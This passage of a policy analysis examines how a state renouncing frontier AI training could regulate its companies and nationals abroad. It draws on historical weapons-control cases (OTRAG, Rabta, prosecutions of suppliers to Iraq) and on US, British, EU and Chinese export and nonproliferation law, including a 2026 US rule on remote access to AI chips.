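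The suspicion lasted for years. In *Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Project*, McCone and Seaborg (1963), the heads of the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned President Kennedy that German money for the French plant might be a way to get around the 1954 commitment. State Department analysts found no evidence of a secret Franco-German weapons program, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The worry was hard to settle because the commitment covered only West German territory, so West Germany could have kept it and still helped to make a bomb in France.

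A state that renounced frontier AI in the same terms could pay for part of a training run in another country and take a copy of the weights as its share, which would be much easier to bring home than 60 kilograms of uranium.

### A rocket company in Zaire and Libya

The talks with France and Italy were between governments. The case of OTRAG, a private West German company, is closer to that of an AI developer renting a cluster. Its founder, the engineer Lutz Kayser, wanted to launch satellites cheaply by bundling simple rockets made from parts such as pipeline tubes and Volkswagen windshield-wiper motors. OTRAG leased about 100,000 square kilometers of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and launched its first rocket there on 17 May 1977, to an altitude of about 20 kilometers.

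Soviet newspapers soon claimed that OTRAG had built a military base, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, condemned the "missile testing center in Zaire". In March 1978 Tad Szulc wrote in the American magazine Penthouse that the company was a front for the West German government, which he said was secretly testing cruise missiles and longer-range ballistic missiles in Africa because the 1954 limits covered only production on German soil.

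The most detailed rebuttal is Reason's *African Deception*, also from 1978. The magazine was hardly neutral, since it favors free markets and admired OTRAG as a private challenger to government space programs, but several of its points are strong. Szulc named no sources, and most of the story had already appeared in a left-wing magazine in Paris. OTRAG's diesel oil and nitric acid could not safely stay in the tanks for long, so a crew would have had to fuel each missile just before launch, in view of enemy satellites. Two Soviet satellites also passed over the site in July 1977 in good conditions for photography, but Moscow never published a picture of a weapon.

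OTRAG also replied that it made its rockets in Stuttgart and only assembled and launched them in Zaire. This was an awkward answer to a charge of evasion, because the 1954 promise applied to manufacturing on German soil. The protocol's definition of a missile included anything whose speed could change after launch, even through combustion, but excluded equipment used for civilian purposes. OTRAG could therefore build satellite launchers anywhere, but if its rockets were weapons, the West German government already had a duty to stop the Stuttgart factory.

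A purely African factory would have been a harder case, partly because Zaire had given up so much authority. Under the lease, as Szulc described it, only OTRAG could discipline its staff in the area, who were exempt from Zairian law, and the government would remove any residents the company did not want there. According to Reason, a nearly bankrupt government might well accept such terms for the money. Under those terms, if West Germany did not regulate OTRAG's work in Zaire, probably nobody would. A Gulf state competing for a large cluster might offer a foreign developer similar freedom.

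Bonn could have pressured the company. West Germany's Foreign Trade Act of 1961 allowed the government to restrict exports and other foreign dealings that threatened peace or the country's foreign relations, so it could have tried to stop parts from leaving Stuttgart. The government had also paid for Kayser's earlier research, and OTRAG tested its engines on a stand rented from a German aerospace research center. But the 1954 promise did not oblige Bonn to use this influence on work abroad.

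According to *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025), West Germany joined the United States and the Soviet Union in resisting OTRAG, and the company had to leave Zaire in 1979. After this political pressure forced it out, OTRAG moved to Libya, a more worrying host. Payne's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats, describes the Libyan job as building a missile production facility. Reason's defense of the company predates the move and covers only Zaire, so the civilian explanation is much less convincing for Libya.

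### Rabta and the German reform

German law finally changed after another case involving Libya. In the 1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a company from Lahr in the Black Forest, helped the Libyan government build a poison gas plant at Rabta. The company disguised the work as a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. Salzgitter, an industrial group owned by the West German government, drew up some of the plans. When the United States made public accusations in early 1989, the government first said it had no proof, then had to admit that German firms were involved.

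In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Imhausen's managing director, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion. Prosecutors relied on what had left Germany and the money that had come back. They could not easily charge him just for helping to build a chemical weapons plant in Libya, because German law generally punished a German's acts abroad only if they were also crimes where they happened. Libya had no reason to outlaw a plant that its own government had ordered.

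West Germany's parliament had already begun to tighten the law, and the reform took effect in November 1990, a month after reunification. It added offences to the War Weapons Control Act, which until then had mainly regulated conventional arms. Anyone who develops, makes or trades in chemical or biological weapons, or promotes such work by others, now faces at least two years in prison, except in some less serious cases. Section 21 applies these offences to Germans anywhere in the world, "regardless of the law of the place".

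Removing the local-law requirement is the most useful part of the reform for an AI agreement. Frontier training would be legal in a host state that had not joined. If a renouncing state relied on an ordinary rule about crimes by its citizens abroad, and that rule required the act to be illegal in both places, its ban would not cover the training it was meant to stop.

Section 21 of the War Weapons Control Act covers nuclear weapons work abroad only in serious cases, such as those that endanger Germany's security or peace between nations. Under section 16, the nuclear offences do not apply to weapons that NATO members control or have commissioned, which fits the arrangement that lets Germany host American bombs. A German physicist may therefore commit a crime under these provisions by helping Libya design a warhead, but not by helping the United States do so.

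The clause on acts abroad also applies only to people. German law does not recognize crimes by companies, although the authorities can fine a company for an offence by its managers and take its profits. So if a German company built a poison gas plant overseas using only foreign managers, section 21 would not apply to the company or the managers.

Iraq added to the pressure for reform. Payne cites an estimate that more than 65 German companies had taken part in Iraq's ballistic missile program. After the Gulf War of 1991, Germany created an independent export office and tripled its staff. By then the government accepted that German expertise could be as dangerous as exported goods, and it began to control the work of German experts on missile and other arms projects outside the OECD group of mostly rich countries.

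### British law goes further

Britain's chemical weapons law covers British companies acting abroad as well as British nationals, though the Chemical Weapons Convention does not expressly require states to cover companies. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to develop, produce, possess, transfer or use a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to acts outside the United Kingdom by British nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom.

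Parliament did the same for nuclear weapons in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Section 47 makes it a crime to take part in developing or producing a nuclear weapon, and covers acts abroad by a "United Kingdom person", which again includes British companies. Ministers can authorize work that would otherwise be illegal, and they have to because Britain makes its own warheads and cooperates closely with the United States.

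Section 50 of the 2001 Act makes it a crime to aid, procure or incite someone who is not a United Kingdom person to do nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work abroad. This largely solves the problem of foreign subsidiaries. If a British company helped its Gulf subsidiary do the forbidden work, the parent would be guilty under section 50, even though section 47 would not cover the subsidiary.

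Before these laws existed, and sometimes afterwards, the British government relied on persuasion. In 1992, according to Payne, it pressed British Aerospace to leave a joint venture in Egypt that was trying to extend the range of Scud missiles. Persuasion can work on a large defense contractor that depends on government orders, but a start-up with foreign investors and no public contracts would have less reason to comply.

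The table shows how each rule would treat a forbidden training run abroad if the drafters replaced the weapons with frontier AI.

| Rule | Company that rents a cluster abroad | Citizen who works for a foreign lab abroad |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany's 1954 promise | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | No express duty, but covers help from people at home | State must make it a crime |
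| German War Weapons Control Act | Reaches German managers; fines possible for the company | A crime, except for NATO members' nuclear weapons |
| British Acts of 1996 and 2001 | A crime if the company is incorporated in Britain | A crime, unless ministers authorize nuclear work |

### Prosecutions of nationals

Strict laws have not led to many convictions. According to *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension* (Rietz, 2001), courts and prosecutors dropped most of the cases against German suppliers to Iraq, and only a few ended in substantial prison terms. Michael Rietz was a defense lawyer for several of the suppliers, so he had some reason to dwell on the authorities' failings, but the details he gives are specific.

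One of Rietz's clients, Dietrich Hinze, ran H&H Metalform with a partner, Peter Hütten. The company sold Iraq nearly $25 million of machines and parts, including machines for shaping the steel tubes used in missiles. The cover story was that the Iraqis needed them for milk and oil separators. A former official of the licensing office also sold advice to exporters, and knew when lenient colleagues would stand in for strict ones. In 1996 a court in Münster sent both partners to prison.

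Another client, Karl-Heinz Schaab, sold Iraq carbon-fiber tubes and secret drawings for a uranium centrifuge, and helped set up a test stand in Baghdad. Prosecutors charged him with treason for handing over the drawings. He went to Brazil, whose supreme court refused to extradite him because it considered the alleged crime political. Germany had the law and the evidence to prosecute Schaab, but it had to wait until he returned voluntarily. In 1999 a court in Munich gave him a five-year sentence, which Rietz calls relatively mild.

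Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, was part of the A. Q. Khan network that supplied Libya's nuclear weapons program. Switzerland agreed to extradite him to Germany. His first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that the defense had not received. He confessed at a second trial, in Stuttgart, and in 2008 the court sentenced him to five and a half years for supporting the program.

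The heaviest sentence came from the Netherlands. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tons of a chemical used to make mustard gas. He bought it in other countries and worked partly through a company in Switzerland. He later lived in Baghdad and returned to the Netherlands only after the American invasion of 2003. Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. In 2005 a court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge but convicted him of the war crimes charge and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised this to 17 years, and the supreme court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009.

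Van Anraat's foreign company did not protect him from prosecution, because jurisdiction was based on his own nationality. But the case also depended on gas attacks that had killed thousands of people. A frontier training run would normally have no victims by the time of trial, so prosecutors would need a specific ban on training.

These prosecutors also had unusual luck with evidence. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to admit United Nations inspectors, who found foreign companies' names on machines and in documents. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 and disclosed much of its supply network. A home state could not expect a Gulf government to open its data centers' records, and even if it eventually did, the model might already have been in use for years.

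### Why a home state should have a duty

The main argument for a duty on the home state is that firms can easily get around a promise that covers only the state's territory. Imhausen needed years, a false project in Hong Kong and a lot of equipment to get a chemical plant built in Libya. An AI company in London could contract for computing power in Abu Dhabi and start training over the network without shipping anything.

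The host state might not stop the run itself. It may have stayed outside the agreement, or, like Zaire, it may have signed away much of its control in return for investment. The home state would then be the only government with both a commitment to the agreement and a recognized legal basis for stopping the run. It would probably also get some of the benefit from the run, through the company's profits and its access to the model.

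A duty would also help the home state prove its good faith. In 1963, five years after de Gaulle ended the nuclear talks, American officials still worried about West Germany's commitment, although they had found no secret program. If West Germany had promised to keep its companies and money out of nuclear weapons work everywhere, and to report what they did abroad, its allies could have checked whether it was keeping its promise.

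### The case against

The nationality principle allows a home state to give orders to its own company abroad. If it does only that, the common objection that it is interfering in the host state's affairs is fairly weak. The host loses a customer, but it had no right to that customer. The objection becomes serious if the home state tries to command the host's own companies, such as a local data center operator, or demands access to the building, but a duty to regulate nationals need not include either.

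Proof is a bigger problem, because a home state cannot enter a foreign data center and a company could describe a forbidden run as routine work for customers, much as Iraq's suppliers talked about milk separators. However, a company that rents computing power leaves contracts, invoices, payment records and engineers' messages at home, and its government can demand all of them.

The invoices are more useful for detecting large runs than small ones. At 40% of peak speed, a single H100 chip would take about 700,000 hours to reach the illustrative limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which could easily go unnoticed among a large company's other computing costs. A run a hundred times larger would cost $140 million to $210 million, and auditors would be much less likely to miss it. So a home state could probably detect its companies'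 biggest foreign runs from financial records alone. For smaller runs it would need the operator's logs, and could require its companies to rent only from operators that agreed to supply them.

Companies can also change nationality. If Britain forbade British companies to train abroad, a founder could incorporate in a state outside the agreement and hire the same people there. This would get around any rule based on incorporation, including the British weapons statutes. It is probably the strongest objection to such a duty. If the duty were badly designed, the renouncing state would probably lose the company, its taxes and its records, while the training continued.

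The possibility that companies will relocate to escape the duty is more a reason to design it carefully than a reason not to impose it. Relocating takes time and money, and a company's staff, investors and intellectual property may not all follow. Anyone who stays behind and helps the company remains under the renouncing state's territorial jurisdiction. Companies could in principle also move to escape laws against foreign bribery, yet many states enforce those laws against their companies.

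### A company renting a cluster abroad

If a British company rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the case for a duty is strong. Britain can identify the company, question its directors and fine it without Emirati consent. The agreement should expressly require each state to prohibit frontier training by companies incorporated under its law, wherever the chips are. It should also cover help to foreign subsidiaries, as section 50 of the 2001 Act does, because setting up a subsidiary is the most obvious way around the rule.

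The state should owe a duty of due diligence, but reasonable steps would have to mean more than passing a law. Germany had export laws throughout the 1980s, but the office that applied them was overworked. A renouncing state could require its companies to report large foreign computing contracts before the work starts and to keep training logs at home. If a company then lied convincingly, the company would be at fault and the state would have a good defense.

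Government money needs a stricter rule, because a state whose ministry or fund pays for a forbidden run abroad has chosen to support it and cannot claim ignorance. A ban on financing such runs would rule out an AI version of the French enrichment plant, where each participating government paid part of the cost and expected part of the product.

### A citizen working for a foreign lab

A British engineer who joins OpenAI in San Francisco is a harder case. The German and British weapons laws suggest that Britain could criminalize the engineer's work even though it is legal in California. But those laws cover work that nearly every government condemns, at least when done for certain customers. Training frontier models is an ordinary, well-paid job in the United States, and many foreigners do it.

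Enforcement would also be weak. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the United States would not send the engineer to Britain for trial. The engineer would risk arrest only by returning to Britain. Some people would refuse the job for that reason, but others would stay away for good or become American citizens. OpenAI could replace most of those who left, so the training run might go ahead with different staff.

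Copying Germany's exemption for its allies would avoid this, but it would also remove most of the rule's effect. Germany was concerned almost entirely with a few governments outside the alliance, whereas most frontier AI work happens at American labs, which the exemption would cover.

A narrower rule would make more sense. States could prohibit their citizens from organizing, financing or directing a forbidden run meant to get around the renunciation, for example by leading a company that has moved abroad to continue the work. This would cover people who were essential to the project, as Hippenstiel-Imhausen and van Anraat were to theirs, but not an employee who had simply taken a job in another country. The rule should also require proof that the person knew the run would exceed the limit, since many engineers work on one component and may never see the total.

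An AI agreement should therefore give companies priority over citizens, the reverse of the Chemical Weapons Convention's emphasis, because very few citizens can contract to buy 100,000 chips as a company can.

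## How do export controls reach companies and computers abroad?

The United States already regulates much of what foreign companies do with AI chips outside its borders, though no treaty gives it that power. It uses the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Like other export controls, these regulations require a license to send certain goods, software, technology or assistance to certain places, users or uses. But more kinds of connection to the United States can trigger the requirement than under most export controls, including some that involve neither American soil nor an American company.

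### Goods that stay American

The oldest basis for controlling items abroad is their origin. A product made in the United States remains subject to American export regulations after it leaves, whoever owns it. If a company in Abu Dhabi buys a server built in Texas and later sells it to a company in Riyadh, the second sale is a "reexport", and the Emirati seller may need an American license. Passing the server to another user inside the UAE, or putting it to a new use there, is an "in-country transfer" and may also need a license. A foreign product can also be covered because of its American parts, usually if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value.

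In the Riyadh sale, the seller is Emirati and the deal takes place in the Gulf, so neither territory nor nationality gives the United States an obvious claim. International law does not assign a nationality to goods, and other governments have long disputed this kind of jurisdiction. But the United States can often secure compliance without settling that dispute. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that nobody may supply with items covered by the regulations without a license. Being listed could cut off a data center operator's supply of Nvidia chips. The United States can therefore punish the operator without sending anyone into the building, an act *Lotus* would forbid.

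### Foreign goods made with American technology

Export controls based only on American origin would miss many AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's best ones. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. The rule covers these chips because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American machines and design software.

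In 2020 BIS used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, which designed chips in China and had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them in Taiwan. Because TSMC used American equipment, it needed a license to supply Huawei, and it stopped doing so. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sending Huawei more than seven million drives. Seagate had argued that its foreign-made drives were outside the rule.

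A separate version covers advanced computing chips. The Biden administration's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, extended it to goods "destined to any location worldwide". The Trump administration has since scrapped most of that rule but kept the worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Not every shipment needs a license. A chip going from Taiwan to London, for example, is generally subject to American law but can be shipped without one unless BIS decides to require it.

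The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same method to chipmaking machines. It exempted shipments from some allies that had suitable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. An AI agreement could use a similar exemption to reward members that enforce the common rules.

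### Help from US persons

American export controls cover certain activities of "US persons" as well as goods. The regulations define a US person as an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. The chip controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022 require US persons to get a license before helping China's most advanced chip factories, even if they supply nothing American.

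Within days the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Their Dutch colleagues could continue any work that Dutch law allowed. This is ordinary nationality jurisdiction, which is much easier to defend than a claim based on a machine's parts. Like other nationality rules, it does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, because the subsidiary is not a US person, but it does cover an American manager who directs the subsidiary's work.

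### Headquarters, parents and the 50% rule

The buyer's identity can also trigger a license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a headquarters test for advanced chips. A supplier needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). The group includes China, Russia and Iran.

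Suppose a Beijing company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore to buy Nvidia chips for a data hall there. The subsidiary is Singaporean under *Barcelona Traction*, but it counts as Chinese under the headquarters test because its parent is in Beijing. BIS does not need to settle the subsidiary's nationality in international law, since it is deciding which customers may receive certain goods.

BIS issued a stricter ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025, but it is not currently in force. It would extend the restrictions on listed companies to any company they own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. Listed companies' holdings would be added together, so if one owned 30% of a Malaysian data center company and another owned 25%, the Malaysian company would be restricted automatically. Without the rule, a listing covers only the company it names, and a subsidiary can often keep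 buying until BIS lists it too.

BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the 50% test therefore does not apply, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. A government can give up an export control in a trade deal because it has no duty to anyone else to keep it. A home state's duty under an AI agreement would be harder to bargain away, since the other members could object.

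### The gap for rented chips

Until November 2026, these rules mostly did not cover customers that rented chips without moving them. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a cluster could therefore rent one in Malaysia, and American officials suspected that some companies were doing so on a large scale.

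Congress has tried to give BIS clear authority over such rentals. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill has not become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

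Meanwhile, the administration had been filling the gap deal by deal. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the administration required individual projects to check their customers, borrowing ideas from the Biden rule it had promised not to enforce.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the administration released a general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

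Under the rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule does not regulate the contract to rent that computing power. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. BIS will review applications case by case.

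The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center lawfully bought its chips for local customers and later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster explains that this holds even if the party holding the chips had no role in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

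For this part of the rule, only the customer's nationality matters. An American company that runs a data center in Malaysia needs a license to serve a Beijing developer, just as a Malaysian company would. Neither would need one under this rule to rent the same machines to a French or British developer. A start-up with Chinese founders but a genuine headquarters in Singapore seems to fall outside the headquarters test. However, BIS expects data centers to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries, so the operator would have to ask who the start-up's investors are.

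The rule covers data centers in any foreign country. It probably does not cover those in the United States, because moving a chip from California to Virginia is not an export. If so, a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia unless another rule stopped it. The operator, the building and the records would all be under American territorial jurisdiction, which would limit the problem for Washington.

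### Which chips, and how many

The controls cover chips that American law classifies as advanced computing items, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, high-bandwidth memory, which holds data next to the processor, is excluded when sold separately. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so an American chip remains covered inside a server that a Taiwanese company built.

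A "significant" amount of computing power is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end AI chips, so the threshold is about 760 of those chips.

That threshold is low for a cloud company but high for a strict AI agreement. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would reach the illustrative treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still complete a training run that the draft treaty forbids. The draft also requires that inspectors have access to any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which is about 2% of the American threshold.

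The threshold applies to each data center or group of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. Otherwise an operator could stay under it by dividing a large cluster on paper. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and that the industry consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites. The Gemini runs described earlier were spread over several data centers, so an agreement that counted computing power one building at a time could miss most of a large run.

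Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them less dangerous. To apply the exemption, an operator would have to know what its customer was doing, and the same hardware could presumably train a language model at other times.

### The five countries and the Gulf

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips to restricted countries. However, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if suppliers report the shipments. Suppliers must report monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

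The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in another group, D:4, and the rule restores the earlier license requirements for that group, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips for the Abu Dhabi and Saudi clusters therefore need a US license before they arrive. The license can set conditions on who uses the site, and the US government can refuse the next shipment if the operator breaks them.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status under the export regulations. This pressures them to use their territorial power to stop evasion in places where the United States has none.

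### Objections to the rule

The main legal doubt is whether BIS may treat renting a chip's computing power to a new customer as a transfer of the chip. One argument that it may is that the regulations already count a change in an item's use or user as an in-country transfer, and a chip that starts working for a Chinese developer has a new use. Against this, the operator keeps the chip throughout, and BIS advised for years that renting out computing power was not covered. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data center projects "contestable". *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports the bill of that name partly because existing controls do not clearly reach rented computing power.

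These doubts are fairly weak for new shipments, where the exporter sends a physical chip and knows who will use it, and stronger when a new customer signs up to use chips already in a foreign data center. Even then, the operator might well comply without waiting for a court to rule, because it will want to buy the next generation of chips.

Other critics object to how the rule came about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented for a BIS rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", and Global Times' *China strongly opposes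 US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The practical burden on operators is finding out who their customers are. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the restricted countries must identify their end users. An operator cannot know whether it has such customers without asking, so in practice most large operators will have to check everyone. The resulting records would be useful to an inspector looking for forbidden training runs.

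### Training for weapons and military intelligence

BIS had already made a narrower attempt to control rented computing. On 13 May 2025 it issued guidance on existing rules against helping weapons programs and military intelligence services. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use advanced chips to train an AI model for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company might also need a license to use chips it already owned for such training.

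The guidance also covered US persons. An American engineer who helped a Malaysian cloud company train a model for Chinese military intelligence might need a license even if none of the chips fell under American law. The November rule applies to chips and adds no similar license requirement for US persons.

The guidance sets no minimum size, so it could cover a small training run, but whether it applies depends on the model's purpose. Purpose is difficult to prove because a developer can train a general model first and find military customers later. The November rule avoids this problem because it depends only on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. It also covers running models as well as training them.

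A state that renounces frontier training would do better to copy the November approach, because its promise would cover that training whatever the model was for. Neither measure depends on the number of operations in a particular training run, but the Biden administration's controls on model weights did. Those controls applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the illustrative treaty limit. The November rule repealed them before anyone had enforced them.

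### The nuclear assistance rules

American nuclear law is a better model for controlling a state's own companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium outside the United States without authorization. The Department of Energy applies this ban through regulations known as Part 810.

Part 810 licenses assistance, including advice, designs and training, so it can apply when no goods leave the country. It covers people and companies under American jurisdiction wherever they work. It also covers work abroad by their subsidiaries, contractors and licensees if the American party directs or controls it. An American firm therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a Gulf subsidiary do the work, as it can under the US-person rule for chips.

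Scrutiny depends on the work and the country. Americans may help with most civil reactor work in a list of approved countries, including Britain and the UAE, under a standing authorization, but must report it to the Department of Energy. Work in other countries, such as China or Russia, generally needs specific permission, and so does help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere. The Secretary of Energy grants permission only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting other agencies. Published information and the results of basic research are exempt.

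The Justice Department used the law to prosecute Szuhsiung Ho, an American nuclear engineer who recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2017, and a court in Tennessee sentenced him to two years in prison. His offence was arranging the help, so prosecutors did not need to trace machines leaving the country, as the German prosecutors of the 1980s had.

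If Britain were a renouncing state and adopted a version of Part 810 for AI, a British company would need permission to design, launch or manage a frontier run in Abu Dhabi, even through a subsidiary. A researcher could still publish a general training method without permission. Britain could also require reports on large runs that are too small to need permission, much as the United States does for ordinary reactor work.

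However, Part 810 still lets the government approve the work it covers. Between late 2017 and early 2019, the Department of Energy granted seven authorizations for preliminary nuclear work with Saudi Arabia and at first kept them from the public. An AI agreement would have to remove that discretion for frontier runs. The government would also still depend on the company to declare its work honestly, because the department has no right to search a foreign site.

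### The European Union and China

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, has a much shorter reach because it mainly controls what leaves EU territory. A French company that ships a listed chip from Lyon to Abu Dhabi needs authorization. If the company buys the chip in Taiwan and sends it straight to Abu Dhabi, it needs authorization only in limited cases, such as when French officials warn that the chip may be for a weapons program. The regulation has no foreign direct product rule and no general headquarters test.

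It also controls technical assistance for weapons programs and certain military uses, based on where a person lives or a company is established. It therefore covers an American engineer living in Paris but not a French engineer living in California. That would leave a gap for citizens who move abroad, but it fits the earlier argument for giving companies priority.

European governments have written a broader rule in EU sanctions law. The sanctions on Russia apply to EU nationals and to companies incorporated under a member state's law, whether they are inside or outside the Union. Since June 2024, EU companies must also use their best efforts to ensure that the foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions. A drafter could adapt these clauses to the training of frontier AI models with few changes, and a parent company would then have to carry out a form of due diligence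 on its Gulf subsidiary.

China uses its export controls largely to keep technology from leaving the country. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers transfers of controlled items out of the country and the supply of those items to foreigners by Chinese citizens and companies. A separate catalogue restricts exports of particular technologies. In August 2020 the government added personalized recommendation technology to it, so ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not sell the app's algorithm to an American buyer without government permission.

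In October 2025 China went further, announcing a license requirement for some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping with rare-earth mining and processing abroad without permission. The license requirement resembles the American rules on parts, and the restriction on help resembles Part 810. In November 2025 China suspended both measures for one year under the truce that led BIS to suspend its 50% rule. A Chinese developer training a model in Malaysia might need permission to send listed technology there, but these controls are not meant to limit how large a model it trains.

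### What a renouncing state could copy

Export controls keep a capability from chosen outsiders, but even perfect enforcement would leave the exporting state and its companies free to build it. Once the chips for Abu Dhabi are licensed, the American rules do not limit the size of the model OpenAI may train there. In January 2026 BIS made some chip sales to China possible, on conditions that protect American developers. According to the Federal Register, exporters may not divert factory capacity from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users receive.

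A state that renounces frontier runs would have to reverse the purpose of export controls. It most needs to stop its own companies, which those controls usually favor. Where the companies go matters little, because a frontier run in Texas breaks the promise as much as one in Malaysia. The state would therefore need to ban what the United States allows under license, with no exemptions for trusted countries.

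Most such states would also lack control over the supplies that make the American rules effective. If Britain forbade G42 to let British companies train in Abu Dhabi, G42 could ignore the order, because it does not depend on Britain for chips. Britain has a little leverage through Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs Nvidia uses alongside many of its AI chips. But Nvidia could use other processors, and a British attempt to control foreign clusters this way would probably start a dispute with the United States. The Netherlands has far more leverage through ASML, although a ban on selling its chipmaking machines would affect future chips and leave existing clusters running.

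The table shows how much of each method would survive if Britain copied it.

| Method | Link to the state | If Britain copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Item's origin | Goods made there | Of little use; few AI chips are British |
| Foreign direct product rule | Goods made with its technology | A weak hold through Arm's designs |
| US-person rule | Citizens, residents and companies | Works for British people and companies; misses foreign subsidiaries |
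| Headquarters or parent test | Where the group's top company is based | Identifies Gulf subsidiaries of British groups; Britain enforces it against the parent |
| November 2026 rule | Chips in a data center that serves certain customers | Works for data centers in Britain; foreign operators could ignore it |
| Part 810 | Help from its people and companies | Works, including for subsidiaries that they control |

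The headquarters test is more useful to Britain than its American purpose suggests. A rule for companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in," Britain would cover DeepMind Technologies, which has an American parent but is headquartered in London. It would also cover a London start-up's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, because the parent is headquartered in Britain. The incorporation rule would miss that subsidiary unless it was a shell.

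Britain could also require data centers on its territory to check their customers, as BIS expects foreign ones to do. For a cluster in Abu Dhabi, it would instead have to require British companies to rent only from operators that share their logs. A large operator with many other customers might refuse, and the British company would have to rent elsewhere or give up the run.

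## Which state prevails when two claim the same lab or data center?

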